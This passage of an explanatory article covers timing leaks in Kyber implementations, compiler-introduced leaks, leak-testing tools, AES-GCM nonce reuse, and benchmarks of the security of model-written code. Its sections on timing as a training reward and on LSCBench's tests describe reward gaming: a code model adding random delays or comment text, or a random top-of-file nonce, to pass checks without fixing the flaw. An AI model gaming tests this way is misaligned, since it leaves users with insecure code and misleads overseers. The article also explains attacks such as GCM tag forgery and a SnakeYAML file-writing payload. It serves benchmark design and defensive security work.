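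A second leak, KyberSlash2, allowed a faster attack. To catch tampered ciphertexts, decapsulation encrypts the recovered message again and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. This re-encryption also divided by 3329. The attacker prepares a ciphertext that decrypts to one of two messages, depending on one secret number. The two messages produce unrelated ciphertexts when encrypted again, so the total time spent on divisions usually differs between them, and the attacker can tell from the time which message was recovered.

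Bernstein and colleagues tried this on a Cortex-M4, a simple processor for embedded devices, running the medium-sized Kyber768. When the board counted its own cycles, there was no noise, and the attack needed 6,144 decapsulations. It took four minutes, mostly to send data over a cable. When a second board did the timing from outside, the attack took 24,576 decapsulations and about 20 minutes. Both versions succeeded in all ten attempts. On a Cortex-A55, a processor found in many smartphones, there was much more noise, and the researchers recovered a key once, using about 37 million decapsulations.

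Three of the researchers had found the first division while verifying a Kyber implementation in Rust, and the reference code's maintainer removed it on 1 December 2023. According to the KyberSlash project's history, Daniel J. Bernstein found it independently and announced it two weeks later. The maintainer asked whether the code's running time actually varied on any particular processor, and Bernstein posted examples. The fix for the second leak followed on 30 December. At least twelve other libraries applied patches, including Amazon's AWS-LC, Cloudflare's CIRCL, Botan and liboqs, though Bernstein and colleagues did not check which of them were exploitable. By the KyberSlash project's count, four code bases still had divisions with secret inputs in June 2024. Google's BoringSSL reportedly never had them.

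### What the compiler and the processor decide

Even when the compiler emits a division, what its running time leaks depends on the processor. The researchers measured division by 3329 on several Arm designs. Kyber's rounding line divides 2t + 1664, which lies between 1664 and 8320, so the measurements show what the division's running time reveals about t.

| Processor | Time to divide by 3329 | First slowdown in the rounding line |
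|---|---|---|
| Cortex-A7 (subroutine) | 20 cycles more from 3329, and small further steps at 4096 and 8192 | t = 833 |
| Cortex-M4 | 3 cycles below 2048, then 5 | t = 192 |
| Cortex-A55 | 3 cycles below 8192, then 4 | t = 3264 |
| Cortex-A72 | 3 cycles below 3329, then 5 | t = 833 |

Compilers can also put back a leak that the programmer deliberately kept out. Kyber's reference code turns each message bit into a number in a way that this simplified version shows:

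```c
bit = (byte >> j) & 1;
mask = -bit;
number = mask & 1665;
```

The first line picks out one secret bit and the second negates it, giving 0 or −1. In binary, −1 is all ones, so the third line yields 0 or 1665 without an `if`. In June 2024, Purnal (2024), in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation*, reported that versions 15 to 18 of the compiler Clang detect what this code computes and replace it with a branch. In C the result would look like this:

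```c
if (bit)
    number = 1665;
else
    number = 0;
```

Both versions compute the same results, and C doesn't guarantee running time, so Clang was allowed to replace one with the other. Clang did this with `-Os`, `-O1` and some other options. Purnal's attack recovered an ML-KEM 512 key on his laptop in under ten minutes.

The developers changed the source, but Bernstein doubted in the same thread that the change would still work if the compiler optimised across files. He preferred to mix in a variable that is always zero but that the compiler must treat as changeable, which keeps it from detecting that the result depends on a single bit. Another contributor, Watson Ladd, replied that compilers might eventually detect this anyway, and that the only real solution was a language whose rules cover timing.

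Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases on a large scale in *Breaking Bad*. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures, using many versions of gcc and of LLVM, the compiler underlying Clang. In each of 44,604 experiments, they ran a cryptographic function with different secret keys and compared the branches it took and the memory addresses it used. They found compiler-introduced leaks on every architecture and at every optimisation level, including in a library whose source code had been formally proved free of them. Their study left out instructions whose duration depends on their operands, so it could not have found KyberSlash.

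### Timing two classes of input

Since the source code doesn't settle whether running time leaks secrets, one option is to measure the compiled program on the actual machine. Dudect, a small tool by Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede, runs a function many times on two classes of input, in random order, and tests whether the average times differ. According to Trail of Bits, a security company, one class is usually a fixed input repeated and the other a fresh random input each time.

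The test is Welch's t-test. If the two classes have average times x̄₁ and x̄₂, variances s₁² and s₂², and n₁ and n₂ measurements, then

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

This t is unrelated to the t in Kyber's code. The denominator estimates how far apart the two averages would typically be by chance. Suppose one class takes 20 cycles longer on average and individual timings in both classes have a standard deviation of 500 cycles. With 1,000 measurements of each class, the denominator is about 22 and t is 0.9, which is indistinguishable from noise. With 10,000 it is 2.8, and with 125,000 it is 10. The number of measurements needed to reach a given t grows with the square of the noise and shrinks with the square of the leak, so reaching 10 with a one-cycle difference would take 50 million measurements per class.

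According to the tool's documentation, a t above 5 very likely indicates a leak, but the program reports "probably not constant time" only above 10. The usual threshold for a single statistical test is about 2, but dudect repeats its test as measurements come in, and each repetition is another chance for a false alarm. In dudect's tests, t reached 1,271 after 370,000 measurements of the standard C function for comparing two blocks of memory, and was still below 3 after 70 million measurements of a constant-time comparison.

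That last result doesn't prove that the comparison is constant-time. Reparaz and colleagues answer "Absolutely not" to the question of whether passing the test means that. Whether the test finds a leak depends heavily on the input classes. The earlier password check stops at the first difference and, in this example, takes 2 extra cycles for each correct byte of a 16-byte password. If the fixed input is a guess with the wrong first byte, it takes almost exactly as long as a random guess, because a random guess gets the first byte right only once in 256 tries. With the same noise as before, dudect would need around 800 billion measurements per class to reach a t of 10, compared with about 49,000 if the fixed input is the correct password. The tester has to know where the leak might be to choose inputs that expose it.

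The test can also raise false alarms. It assumes that measurements are independent, but one run changes the processor's memory cache and so affects the next. Another statistical tool had reported a leak that researchers could not confirm by reading the code. When Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues re-examined that case in *SILENT* (2025), they found that the measurements were strongly correlated. They also point out that with enough data these tests flag any timing difference, even one that is useless to an attacker. Their method lets the tester ignore leaks below a chosen size. On the Kyber division, it reported no leak with a threshold of 100 nanoseconds but did report one with a threshold of one clock cycle. Both thresholds come from published estimates of what an attacker can detect.

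### Comparing two copies

The formal check covers all secrets at once. It takes two copies of the program, gives them the same public input, and leaves their secrets, s and s′, as unknowns. At every branch and memory access, an automated solver checks whether any choice of s and s′ could make the copies behave differently. If none can at any of these points, no two secrets can be told apart by observing the program's branches and memory accesses. Pairing the copies turns a hyperproperty into a safety property, because a violation now occurs at a definite point in a single run of the pair. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) lists one such tool, Binsec/Rel, which works on compiled programs.

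The check's result on Kyber's rounding line depends on what the person running it counts as observable. If only branches and addresses count, the two copies never differ and the line passes. If the numbers entering a division also count, the solver immediately returns t = 0 and t′ = 1, which lead to divisions of 1664 and 1666. Those two divisions take the same time on every processor in the table, so the alarm is cautious, but it points at the right line. The proof covers every secret, but only for the kinds of leak that someone thought to list.

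Bernstein and colleagues used a similar but stricter and simpler check. They labelled every value in their code as secret or public and had a type checker reject any division of a secret. It flagged KyberSlash1 at once but missed KyberSlash2, because the researchers had labelled the re-encrypted ciphertext public, a natural mistake since ciphertexts normally are. The check also covers only the source code, so a compiler can still introduce a leak.

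For compiled programs, the researchers used Valgrind, the tool whose warnings led to Debian's disaster. A tester can mark a secret as uninitialised, and Valgrind then reports every branch or address that depends on it. The researchers made it report divisions too. Checking 1,283 implementations of cryptographic algorithms took 87 minutes on a machine with 128 cores, and a further run flagged 556 lines of code in 139 implementations. The researchers don't claim that these lines are exploitable. Valgrind checks only the code that a particular run executes.

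A proof that code computes the right answers does not rule out timing leaks. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) proved in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* that ML-KEM code in Microsoft's cryptographic library meets its standard on every input. The proof did not cover timing, and Microsoft checks the compiled programs for leaks separately.

### Timing as a training reward

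If a trainer used dudect as the security score for a code model, noise would be the first problem. With a threshold that allowed false alarms 5% of the time, a group of eight constant-time programs would have about a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one failing. The update would then push the model away from a constant-time program. A stricter threshold has fewer false alarms but misses small leaks unless the trainer takes more measurements. At 100 microseconds a run, the 20-cycle leak above takes 25 seconds to detect for each program, and a one-cycle leak takes nearly three hours.

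Whether the flaw shows up depends just as much on the hardware. A training sandbox on an ordinary server, compiling with `-O3`, would turn Kyber's division into a multiplication, so the original line and its repair would score the same. To catch the flaw, the trainer would have to compile each attempt with several compilers and options and run it on several kinds of processor.

A model could also raise its score without removing the leak by adding a random delay. If the delay made the timings ten times noisier, the t of 10 in the example would fall to 1, but an attacker could still average out the noise with a hundred times as many measurements. Some tools distinguish this outcome from a pass. For example, tacet, a testing library for Rust, can return "inconclusive" or "unmeasurable" as well as pass or fail. The reward rule of Le and colleagues counts an undetermined result as a pass, so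 it would reward the model for adding the delay.

Comparing two runs instruction by instruction avoids the noise of timing measurements, since the same program gets the same result every time. Schneider and colleagues ran the comparison in an emulator, which also let them cover processors they didn't have. Using this comparison as a reward would still require someone to label the secrets in every task and list the instructions that leak, and experts got a label wrong in Kyber.

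Asking a language model to review the code takes less work, but models can miss these leaks too. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark of questions about computer architecture, includes a question about whether the timing of a short function that looks for duplicates in a list reveals anything about the list's contents. It does, because the function joins two conditions with C's `&&`, which evaluates the second only if the first is true. A leading model wrongly answered that every comparison ran unconditionally. This is only one question about reading code, so it doesn't show how often models write code with timing leaks.

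## Encryption code written by language models

Unlike Debian's developers and Kyber's designers, most programmers never work on the internals of cryptographic code. They call a library that handles the arithmetic and leaves a few choices to the caller, such as where the key comes from. Specialists call a wrong choice a misuse of the library, and misuse is common. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, cite a study of 11,748 Android apps that found misuse in 10,327 of them. Code models learn from public code, including its mistakes. Elsayed and colleagues measured how often models make such mistakes in Rust, and CIPHER, a benchmark from February 2026, did the same for Python.

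### A nonce used twice

AES is the most widely used cipher for bulk data. AES-GCM is a way of using it that hides a message and also attaches a 16-byte tag, which lets the receiver detect changes. It takes a key, a message and a nonce, a number that the caller must use only once with each key. The manual page for Python's *cryptography* library, *Authenticated encryption*, warns in capital letters never to reuse a nonce. This program does so on every call:

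```python
from cryptography.hazmat.primitives.ciphers.aead import AESGCM

NONCE = bytes(12)                    # twelve zero bytes

def encrypt(key, message):
    return AESGCM(key).encrypt(NONCE, message, None)

def decrypt(key, ciphertext):
    return AESGCM(key).decrypt(NONCE, ciphertext, None)
```

Like Debian's keys, this program passes the round-trip test of encrypting a message and decrypting it again. It also passes a more careful test that alters one byte of the ciphertext and checks that `decrypt` raises an error.

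GCM turns the key and the nonce into a stream of random-looking bytes, the keystream, and combines it with the message by XOR. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, so applying the same keystream again restores the message. Suppose the keystream starts with the bytes 3A 91 C7 5E (in hexadecimal) and the program encrypts two messages under one key:

| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 |
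|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message, SELL | 53 | 45 | 4C | 4C |
| Second message, HOLD | 48 | 4F | 4C | 44 |
| First ciphertext | 69 | D4 | 8B | 12 |
| Second ciphertext | 72 | DE | 8B | 1A |
| XOR of the two ciphertexts | 1B | 0A | 00 | 08 |
| XOR of the two messages | 1B | 0A | 00 | 08 |

The last two rows agree because the keystream cancels out. An attacker who has only the ciphertexts can see from the 00 that the messages share their third letter. If the attacker correctly guesses that the first message is SELL, combining it with the bottom row gives HOLD. The attacker can then also recover the keystream and read the first four letters of every other message encrypted with that key.

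The tag fails as well. For a message of up to 16 bytes with no extra data, the tag is

T = C·H² + L·H + M

where C is the ciphertext padded with zeros, L encodes its length, H is a secret that depends only on the key, and M depends on the key and the nonce. Addition here is XOR, and multiplication follows the rules of a finite field with 2^128 elements. Two messages of equal length under the same nonce have the same L and the same M, so adding their tags gives

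T₁ + T₂ = (C₁ + C₂)·H²

The attacker knows everything in this equation except H, and can find H by dividing and taking the square root, which always exists and is unique in this field. The first equation then gives M. With H and M, the attacker can make a valid tag for any ciphertext under that nonce. Since H doesn't depend on the nonce, the attacker can also alter messages that were encrypted under the same key with proper nonces. Antoine Joux described this attack to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2006. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) still lists it as a significant limitation of GCM.

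The program above would fail an additional test that encrypts the same message twice with one key and checks that the ciphertexts differ. But a program that counts its nonces up from zero each time it starts passes this test and repeats nonces after the first restart. "Never use a nonce twice" is a safety property that must hold for the whole life of the key, which may include many restarts and several servers. A unit test usually makes a new key, uses it for a few milliseconds and throws it away.

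NIST allows up to 2^32 messages per key with random nonces. At that limit, the chance of a repeated nonce is about 2^−33, by the same birthday calculation as for Debian's keys. The number of messages a key will encrypt is usually not written in the function. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments on SP 800-38D*, open until July 2026, proposes a wider version of GCM, and the earlier call estimated that such a design could allow 2^64 messages. Another option is AES-SIV. According to the Python manual, a repeated nonce in AES-SIV reveals only whether the same message was encrypted twice, and the tag still protects against forgery.

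### What CIPHER measured

CIPHER has 150 Python tasks, each covering one type of cryptographic flaw. Each task has a neutral wording, one that asks for secure code and one that steers the model towards the flaw. Seven models answered each of the 450 prompts five times, which makes 2,250 programs per model.

Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the programs. It received only the code, with line numbers, and a list of 58 flaw types. It had instructions to ignore comments and reassuring names such as `secure_key`, and to quote the lines behind every finding. It judged each program several times, and the final result was the majority vote. The table shows the share of programs with at least one flaw.

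| Model | Prompt steers to flaw | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks for security | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 68.8% | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 65.3% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 90.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.5% | 80.7% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 84.5% | 71.3% | 72.8% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 62.9% | 53.7% | 51.3% | 56.0% |
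| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 81.7% | 76.1% | 73.3% | 77.1% |

CIPHER reports that vulnerability rates stay at 56–89% "even under explicit secure prompting", but that range comes from the last column, which also includes prompts that steer towards a flaw. With only the prompts that ask for security, the range is 51–88%. The paper's conclusion still holds, since asking for security lowered the average across models by just 2.5 percentage points from the neutral wording. These prompts often removed the flaw they targeted but left others in the program.

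It is less clear how far to trust the percentages themselves. The paper reports a manual check of 210 judged programs. It describes them as 9.33% of the total, but they are 9.33% of one model's 2,250 programs and only 1.3% of the programs from all seven models. The check found one recurring error, in which the judge objected to a hashing function for supporting more variants than the prompt had requested. The paper also acknowledges that the judge, GPT-4o, might share blind spots with the newer GPT models it judged. The real uncertainty is larger than the reported standard errors of about one point, which assume that all 2,250 programs are independent although they come from 150 tasks.

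The ranking is also odd, with the fewest flaws in code from a small open model from 2024 and the most in code from Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because CIPHER counts flaws without testing whether the program works, so a program that did nothing would score perfectly. A fuller program that also saves its key to a file has more that the judge could mark as a flaw.

### Facts outside the function

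The commonest finding was encryption without authentication, meaning without a tag or anything else that reveals tampering. By CIPHER's counts, it made up about a quarter of all the flaws. Fixed or repeated nonces, weak key derivation and hard-coded keys also came up again and again. For each of these, whether the code is safe depends on something the function doesn't show:

| Error | What decides whether it is dangerous |
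|---|---|
| Fixed initialisation value (a nonce or similar starting input) | Whether the key ever encrypts a second message |
| Missing authentication | Whether something else, such as a signature on the whole file, detects changes |
| Weak key derivation | Whether the input is a password or already a long random secret |
| Key of the wrong origin | Where the caller got the bytes passed in as the key |

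The program with the fixed nonce is safe if its caller makes a new key for every message. Missing authentication matters when an attacker can change the ciphertext in transit. Without a tag, an attacker who expects the message SELL can XOR its ciphertext with 1B 0A 00 08, and the receiver will read HOLD. This attack fails if the ciphertext travels over a connection that already checks for changes.

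Key derivation turns a password or other secret into a key. A single hash is enough if the secret is 32 random bytes, but not if it is a short password. There are only about 209 billion passwords of eight lowercase letters, and an attacker computing a billion hashes a second would try them all in three and a half minutes. Repeating the hash 100,000 times for each guess raises that to about eight months. A function that receives a 32-byte key runs the same way whether the bytes came from a secure random number generator, Debian's broken one or a line in the source code.

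CIPHER instructed its judge not to assume that missing code is correct and to flag missing authentication. These rules are sensible for a reviewer, but they lead the benchmark to count as flawed some programs that would be safe in the setting where they are used. Its percentages therefore don't measure how many programs could be attacked.

### Static analysers on Rust programs

Elsayed and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder for complete Rust programs that encrypt and decrypt with AES-256-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305, another cipher with a nonce and a tag. They used four prompts. The shortest named only the task and the library. The second added requirements, including that the code compile and be "cryptographically secure". The third made the model first answer three questions, one of them about the cipher's most critical security requirement. The last listed common mistakes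 next to the correct library calls. They collected ten programs for each combination of model, cipher and prompt, 240 in all.

Only 56 of the programs compiled. Of these, 21 came from the short prompt, 17 from the list of mistakes, 14 from the added requirements and 4 from the questions. The researchers attribute most of the failures from the questions to calls to functions that don't exist, such as `generate_nonce()`. But their own security prompt recommends a function of that name, and one of the programs that compiled uses it, so some of these failures may have come from missing imports or incorrect calls. GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder never produced a working ChaCha20 program. Gemini produced 15, but only three for AES.

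The researchers set the models' randomness to zero, so the ten answers to each prompt may have been nearly identical. They treated all 240 answers as independent in their significance tests, which makes the differences between prompts look more certain than they are.

They then ran two analysers on the 56 programs. CodeQL, with 38 security queries, raised two alerts on a single program, and both were false. They concerned code like this:

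```rust
let mut nonce = [0u8; 12];
OsRng.fill_bytes(&mut nonce);
```

The first line creates an array of twelve zeros, and the second overwrites it with secure random bytes. CodeQL reported a hard-coded value because it didn't connect the two lines. The researchers' own analyser, which has nine rules for cryptographic mistakes, found two serious flaws that CodeQL missed. One program used the text "an example very very secret key." as its key. The other generated a random nonce and encrypted two messages with it. Each line of that second program is correct on its own, so only a tool that has a rule against reusing nonces and tracks where each one goes can detect the problem. The prompt for that program had made the model think about the cipher's most critical requirement first.

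The study's headline figure is that 57% of the compiled programs contained vulnerabilities. All 32 vulnerable programs called `unwrap()` or `expect()` on a cryptographic operation, and these calls stop the program if the operation fails. An attacker who can send a server a malformed message could crash it this way, but could not read anything. The two serious flaws affected 3.6% of the compiled programs (95% confidence interval 1% to 12%). By the study's counts, at least 13 of the 17 compiled programs written from the list of mistakes made one of these calls, although the list prohibited `unwrap()` but not `expect()`.

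The comparison favours the researchers' own analyser, because they wrote it for the mistakes they expected and an earlier version had missed the example key. On 20 test cases adapted from a Java benchmark, the analyser found 14 of 18 flaws and raised no false alarms. It is hard to judge a function without its surrounding code, however, and two of the analyser's rules can flag correct code. One flags any loop that encrypts without generating fresh randomness inside it, even if the loop correctly counts its nonces upwards. Another flags any file that encrypts but never generates secure random bytes, even if the caller supplies a proper key and nonce.

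Java has better specialised tools, and language models can compete with them. *Beyond Rules* compared three analysers with several models and found that GPT-4o-mini did better than the analysers on two of three sets of known misuses. Errors are also hard to count because the same error appears under different labels. Elsayed and colleagues classify nonce reuse as CWE-329, while *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) assigns it to CWE-323. That audit also found a National Vulnerability Database record that listed repeated GCM nonces as CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information. Collecting examples by CWE number would therefore miss some.

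### Newer models

Both studies tested models that are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest models in CIPHER came out in late 2025. Both studies also asked for a whole program in one reply. A coding agent in late 2026 would compile its Rust program, read the errors and try again, so the 23% compilation rate is weak evidence about current practice. The missing security requirement is more realistic, since people often ask for a feature without mentioning security.

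The newest model with published results on writing this kind of code seems to be GPT-5.5, in a version from April 2026. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) gave it 36 descriptions of Java tasks, 30 times each, with its reasoning switched off. They checked for 13 kinds of misuse with an analyser and by hand, and found at least one in 36.6% of the programs that compiled and used the required library. In 2024, other researchers found misuse in about 70% of ChatGPT's programs on the same benchmark. Lu, Spero and colleagues detected no mistakes in GPT-5.5's digital signatures or random number generation, but many in its key derivation, key storage and secure connections. A general instruction to write secure, modern code cut the misuse rate by 18.9 percentage points, a much bigger effect than in CIPHER.

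CIPHER warns that developers could tune models to do well on its patterns without making their code more secure. The researchers plan to publish the full list of flaws and the scoring program so that others can extend the benchmark and detect overfitting, but a developer could also train on them. An experiment by Lu and colleagues shows how much a model can gain from knowing the patterns. They added to each prompt the five most relevant of 13 short notes, each describing one kind of misuse and how to avoid it. GPT-5.5 then wrote 1,016 valid programs with no known misuse. Lu and colleagues scored the programs for the same 13 kinds of misuse that the notes described, and they caution that the result can't show whether the model would avoid other mistakes.

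A model trained to avoid constant nonces could, for instance, learn to write `NONCE = os.urandom(12)` at the top of the file. Because the value is random, an analyser looking for fixed bytes would not flag it, and the round-trip test would still pass. But every message encrypted until the program restarts would use the same nonce.

Work on smaller models suggests that a model's ability to avoid one mistake may not carry over well to others. In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) gave five open models pairs of programs that differed only in one cryptographic choice and measured how the models' internal activity changed between the two. The same repair in different programming languages produced similar changes, with an average similarity of 0.61 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Different repairs in the same language scored 0.10 to 0.13.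 The changes still shared a component, and adding it to the models' internal activity while they wrote new code raised the share of secure choices by 5 to 15 percentage points.

Cryptography tests of models released since mid-2026 have mostly measured how well they break it. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each found a previously unreported attack that recovers the key of the SpoC cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, an earlier Mythos model found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries. These models clearly know a lot about how encryption fails, but GPT-4o and Gemini could also often state the rule about nonces. A benchmark for attackers doesn't measure whether a model applies such rules when someone simply asks it to encrypt a file.

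## Working but insecure features: SusVibes and LSCBench

Researchers first measured the security of model-written code on short completions and later on whole features. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types. They gave it unfinished programs in which an easy mistake would create a vulnerability. Using CodeQL and manual checks, they found that about 40% of the completions were vulnerable. BaxBench, published by Mark Vero and colleagues in 2025, has 392 tasks that ask a model to build the server side of a web application from scratch. Its graders attack the running server with exploits, which are inputs or scripts that trigger a vulnerability. For a task that asks for a service to convert ZIP files, the tests look for leaked secrets and for files that an attacker has overwritten or deleted,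 which is the kind of damage `unpack` allows.

Neither benchmark covers what programmers do most often, which is to add a feature to a large existing project. SusVibes and LSCBench do. Both take features that human developers once wrote insecurely and ask an AI agent to write them again. (An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and revise its work.)

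### Features from just before a fix

The name SusVibes refers to vibe coding, in which a user describes the software they want in plain language and accepts what an agent writes with little review. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (first posted in December 2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from more than 20,000 vulnerability fixes in open-source projects. For each suitable fix, they took the project as it was just before the fix, when the feature worked but had the flaw. One agent deleted the feature, and another wrote a request describing only what the feature should do. The agent under test then has to add the feature back to a project with an average of 236,000 lines of code.

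The functional tests were already in the project before the fix, and the developers added the security tests with the fix. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the project without the feature failed both sets, the vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both. This left 186 tasks, all in Python, covering 79 types of weakness.

Zhao and colleagues call the joint pass rate "SecPass", although it measures function as well as security. In their tests, Claude 4 Sonnet running in an agent program called SWE-agent produced the most working solutions, but about four in five of those were insecure. Le and colleagues later ran newer models on the same tasks as a baseline for a repair method, which raised the joint pass rate by three to five percentage points. They report averages over three agent programs.

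| Model | Agent program | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Share of working solutions that were secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-agent | 37.1% | 12.9% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Average of three | 44.1% | 12.4% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Average of three | 62.5% | 19.0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | Average of three | 68.8% | 20.3% | 29% |
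| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Average of three | 81.9% | 20.8% | 25% |

The figures in the last column do not trend upward as the functional pass rate rises. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's functional pass rate was 13 points higher than GPT-5.4's, but its joint pass rate was only half a point higher. GPT-5.4 did best in an agent program called OpenCode, where 93.0% of its solutions worked and 28.5% were also secure. On some tasks, the scoring rules let a solution pass despite failing a few tests, so even these figures are slightly too high.

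The agents in the original experiments already had a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues then told Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness each task involved. This raised its joint pass rate from 11.8% to 15.1% but lowered its functional pass rate from 57.0% to 55.4%. In another experiment, the agent had to choose the relevant weakness types from a list before it started. It chose about seven types per task but still missed at least a third of the relevant ones, and its functional pass rate fell to 50.0%.

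One task shows how hard it can be to write a test for such a feature. Django, a Python framework for websites, checks passwords with a function called `verify_password`. The check is deliberately slow, and Django takes just as long for usernames that don't exist, so that an attacker can't learn from the delay which accounts are real. For accounts that exist but have no usable password, the secure version of `verify_password` runs a fake check that takes as long as a real one. Claude 4 Sonnet's version always gave the right answer, but it returned at once for these accounts, so an attacker could identify them by the faster reply.

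This is the same timing rule as in the earlier password example, so a direct test would have to compare running times. The Django project's test is named `test_make_password_calls`, which suggests that it counts function calls instead. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, examined the tests of several other benchmarks and found a Django test in SusVibes that checks for a call to a protective function. Such a test gives the same result every time but would fail a solution that equalised the delay in another way. Zhao and colleagues reviewed all their security tests by hand and rewrote those that depended too closely on the original fix.

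### One vulnerability, three sizes of task

Wu and colleagues, from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, built LSCBench in October 2026 from 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Of these, 115 have CVE numbers, and five security experts built the other 35, all in Java, from flaws in their own companies' code. Each vulnerability gives three tasks, for a total of 450.

In the smallest task, the agent fills in a gap where the vulnerable function used to be. Wu and colleagues always remove complete functions, because a gap in the exact shape of the fix would reveal it. The medium task removes every file that the fix changed, and the largest removes a whole section of the project, up to about 8,000 lines. The agent has to write a median of 94 lines for the function, 480 for the files and 2,480 for the section.

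The agent works from a detailed specification that contains no security advice. A language model, Qwen3.8-Max, wrote the specifications from the vulnerable code and the tests, without access to the fix. A second agent, which had the fix, looked for sentences that required the vulnerable design or gave away the repair. The experts then checked every clause. Everything in a specification has to be true of both the vulnerable version and the repaired one. For example, the specification for a service that connects disks to a server lists the command that the program must run, but not how to start it. Passing the command to a shell as one string lets an attacker add a second command after a semicolon, which passing the arguments as a list prevents.

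Six models attempted each task once, without internet access and with at most 500 steps. They could build and run the project but could not see the tests until they had finished.

### Tests that a comment could pass

Most of the public vulnerabilities came with tests from an earlier collection, CVE-Factory. The experts found that many of these tests read the program's source code instead of running it. Some searched the repaired file for a keyword or the text of an error message. Others matched a pattern in a page sent by the server, and adding a single comment line made the vulnerable version of one program pass such a test. Used as a training reward, tests like these would teach a model to produce the text they look for, whether or not it fixes the vulnerability.

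Wu and colleagues therefore wrote new tests, using Qwen3.8-Max for much of the work. Each security test sends a real attack through the program's normal entry point, such as a web request or a command, and checks what happens. The functional tests have to use the same entry point, so an agent that blocks it to stop the attack also fails the functional tests. A test that can't run counts as a failure. As in SusVibes, the vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both.

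Wu and colleagues then added a control that SusVibes doesn't have. They pasted every line of the fix into the vulnerable program as a comment. Comments don't run, so the program still had the flaw, but its source code contained the whole repair. If this version passed the security tests, the tests were checking the source text rather than the program's behavior, and the researchers dropped the task.

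Another control was an agent that does nothing. It should fail both sets of tests, and it did on 754 of 762 candidate tasks. On the other eight, it passed the security tests, mostly because the service couldn't start without the missing code, so no attack could succeed. This is the same problem as with the empty `unpack` function. Wu and colleagues removed the affected vulnerabilities.

These checks make it unlikely that a program passes because of its wording. A passing program may still be insecure, because the median vulnerability has only five security tests and an attacker could try an approach they don't cover. The program can also contain flaws other than the one the tests look for. For both reasons, the joint pass rates are too high. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues chose the public vulnerabilities partly for their difficulty, and in every case a human developer had already made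 the mistake. The rates therefore don't estimate how often agents write vulnerable code in everyday work.

### What six agents wrote

The table shows results on all 450 tasks. The last column comes from a second run of four of the models, in which each task included a one-sentence request for secure code.

| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Joint pass rate with a security reminder |
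|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | Not tested |

Kimi K3 wrote the most working programs and the fewest secure ones. Qwen3.8-Max came third, although it had helped write the tests and specifications, which might have given it an advantage. For 252 of the 450 tasks, no model wrote a program that was both working and secure.

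Success on one size of task was a poor predictor of success on the others. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on at least one of the three tasks for 57 vulnerabilities, but on all three for only 18. Each model had one attempt per task, so part of this difference may be due to chance.

In Wu and colleagues' results, the joint pass rate rose between the smallest tasks and the largest for three models and fell for the other three. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 20.0% to 30.7%, and Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 also rose. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 22.7% to 16.0%, partly because many of its larger programs didn't work. Wu and colleagues nevertheless write that the rate stays level or rises with task size for every model. They suggest that an agent filling a gap tends to follow the surrounding code, which was built around the vulnerable version, while one writing a larger section can choose its own design.

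The experts also read the records of 120 failed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. Memorization is a general problem for benchmarks that use public projects, and here it lowers the models' scores because they often remember the flawed version. Claude Fable 5 also failed some attempts because Anthropic's content filters rejected them.

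### An import that creates files

One of the Java tasks removes the file `ImportExportService.java` from a platform that stores configuration settings. The missing code exports settings as a ZIP archive of YAML files and imports such archives. YAML is a text format in which a line such as `timeout: 30` gives a name and its value. Under the 208-line specification, the program must parse each file into names and values, and the agent may decide how.

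The project uses a Java library called SnakeYAML. By default, the library accepts tags that start with two exclamation marks and name a Java class, and it creates an object of that class. An attacker could upload an archive that contains this line:

```yaml
!!java.io.FileWriter ["/srv/app/marker"]
```

`FileWriter` is a standard Java class for writing to files. Creating a `FileWriter` creates the file, or empties it if it already exists, so the attacker can damage files on the server before the program reads any settings.

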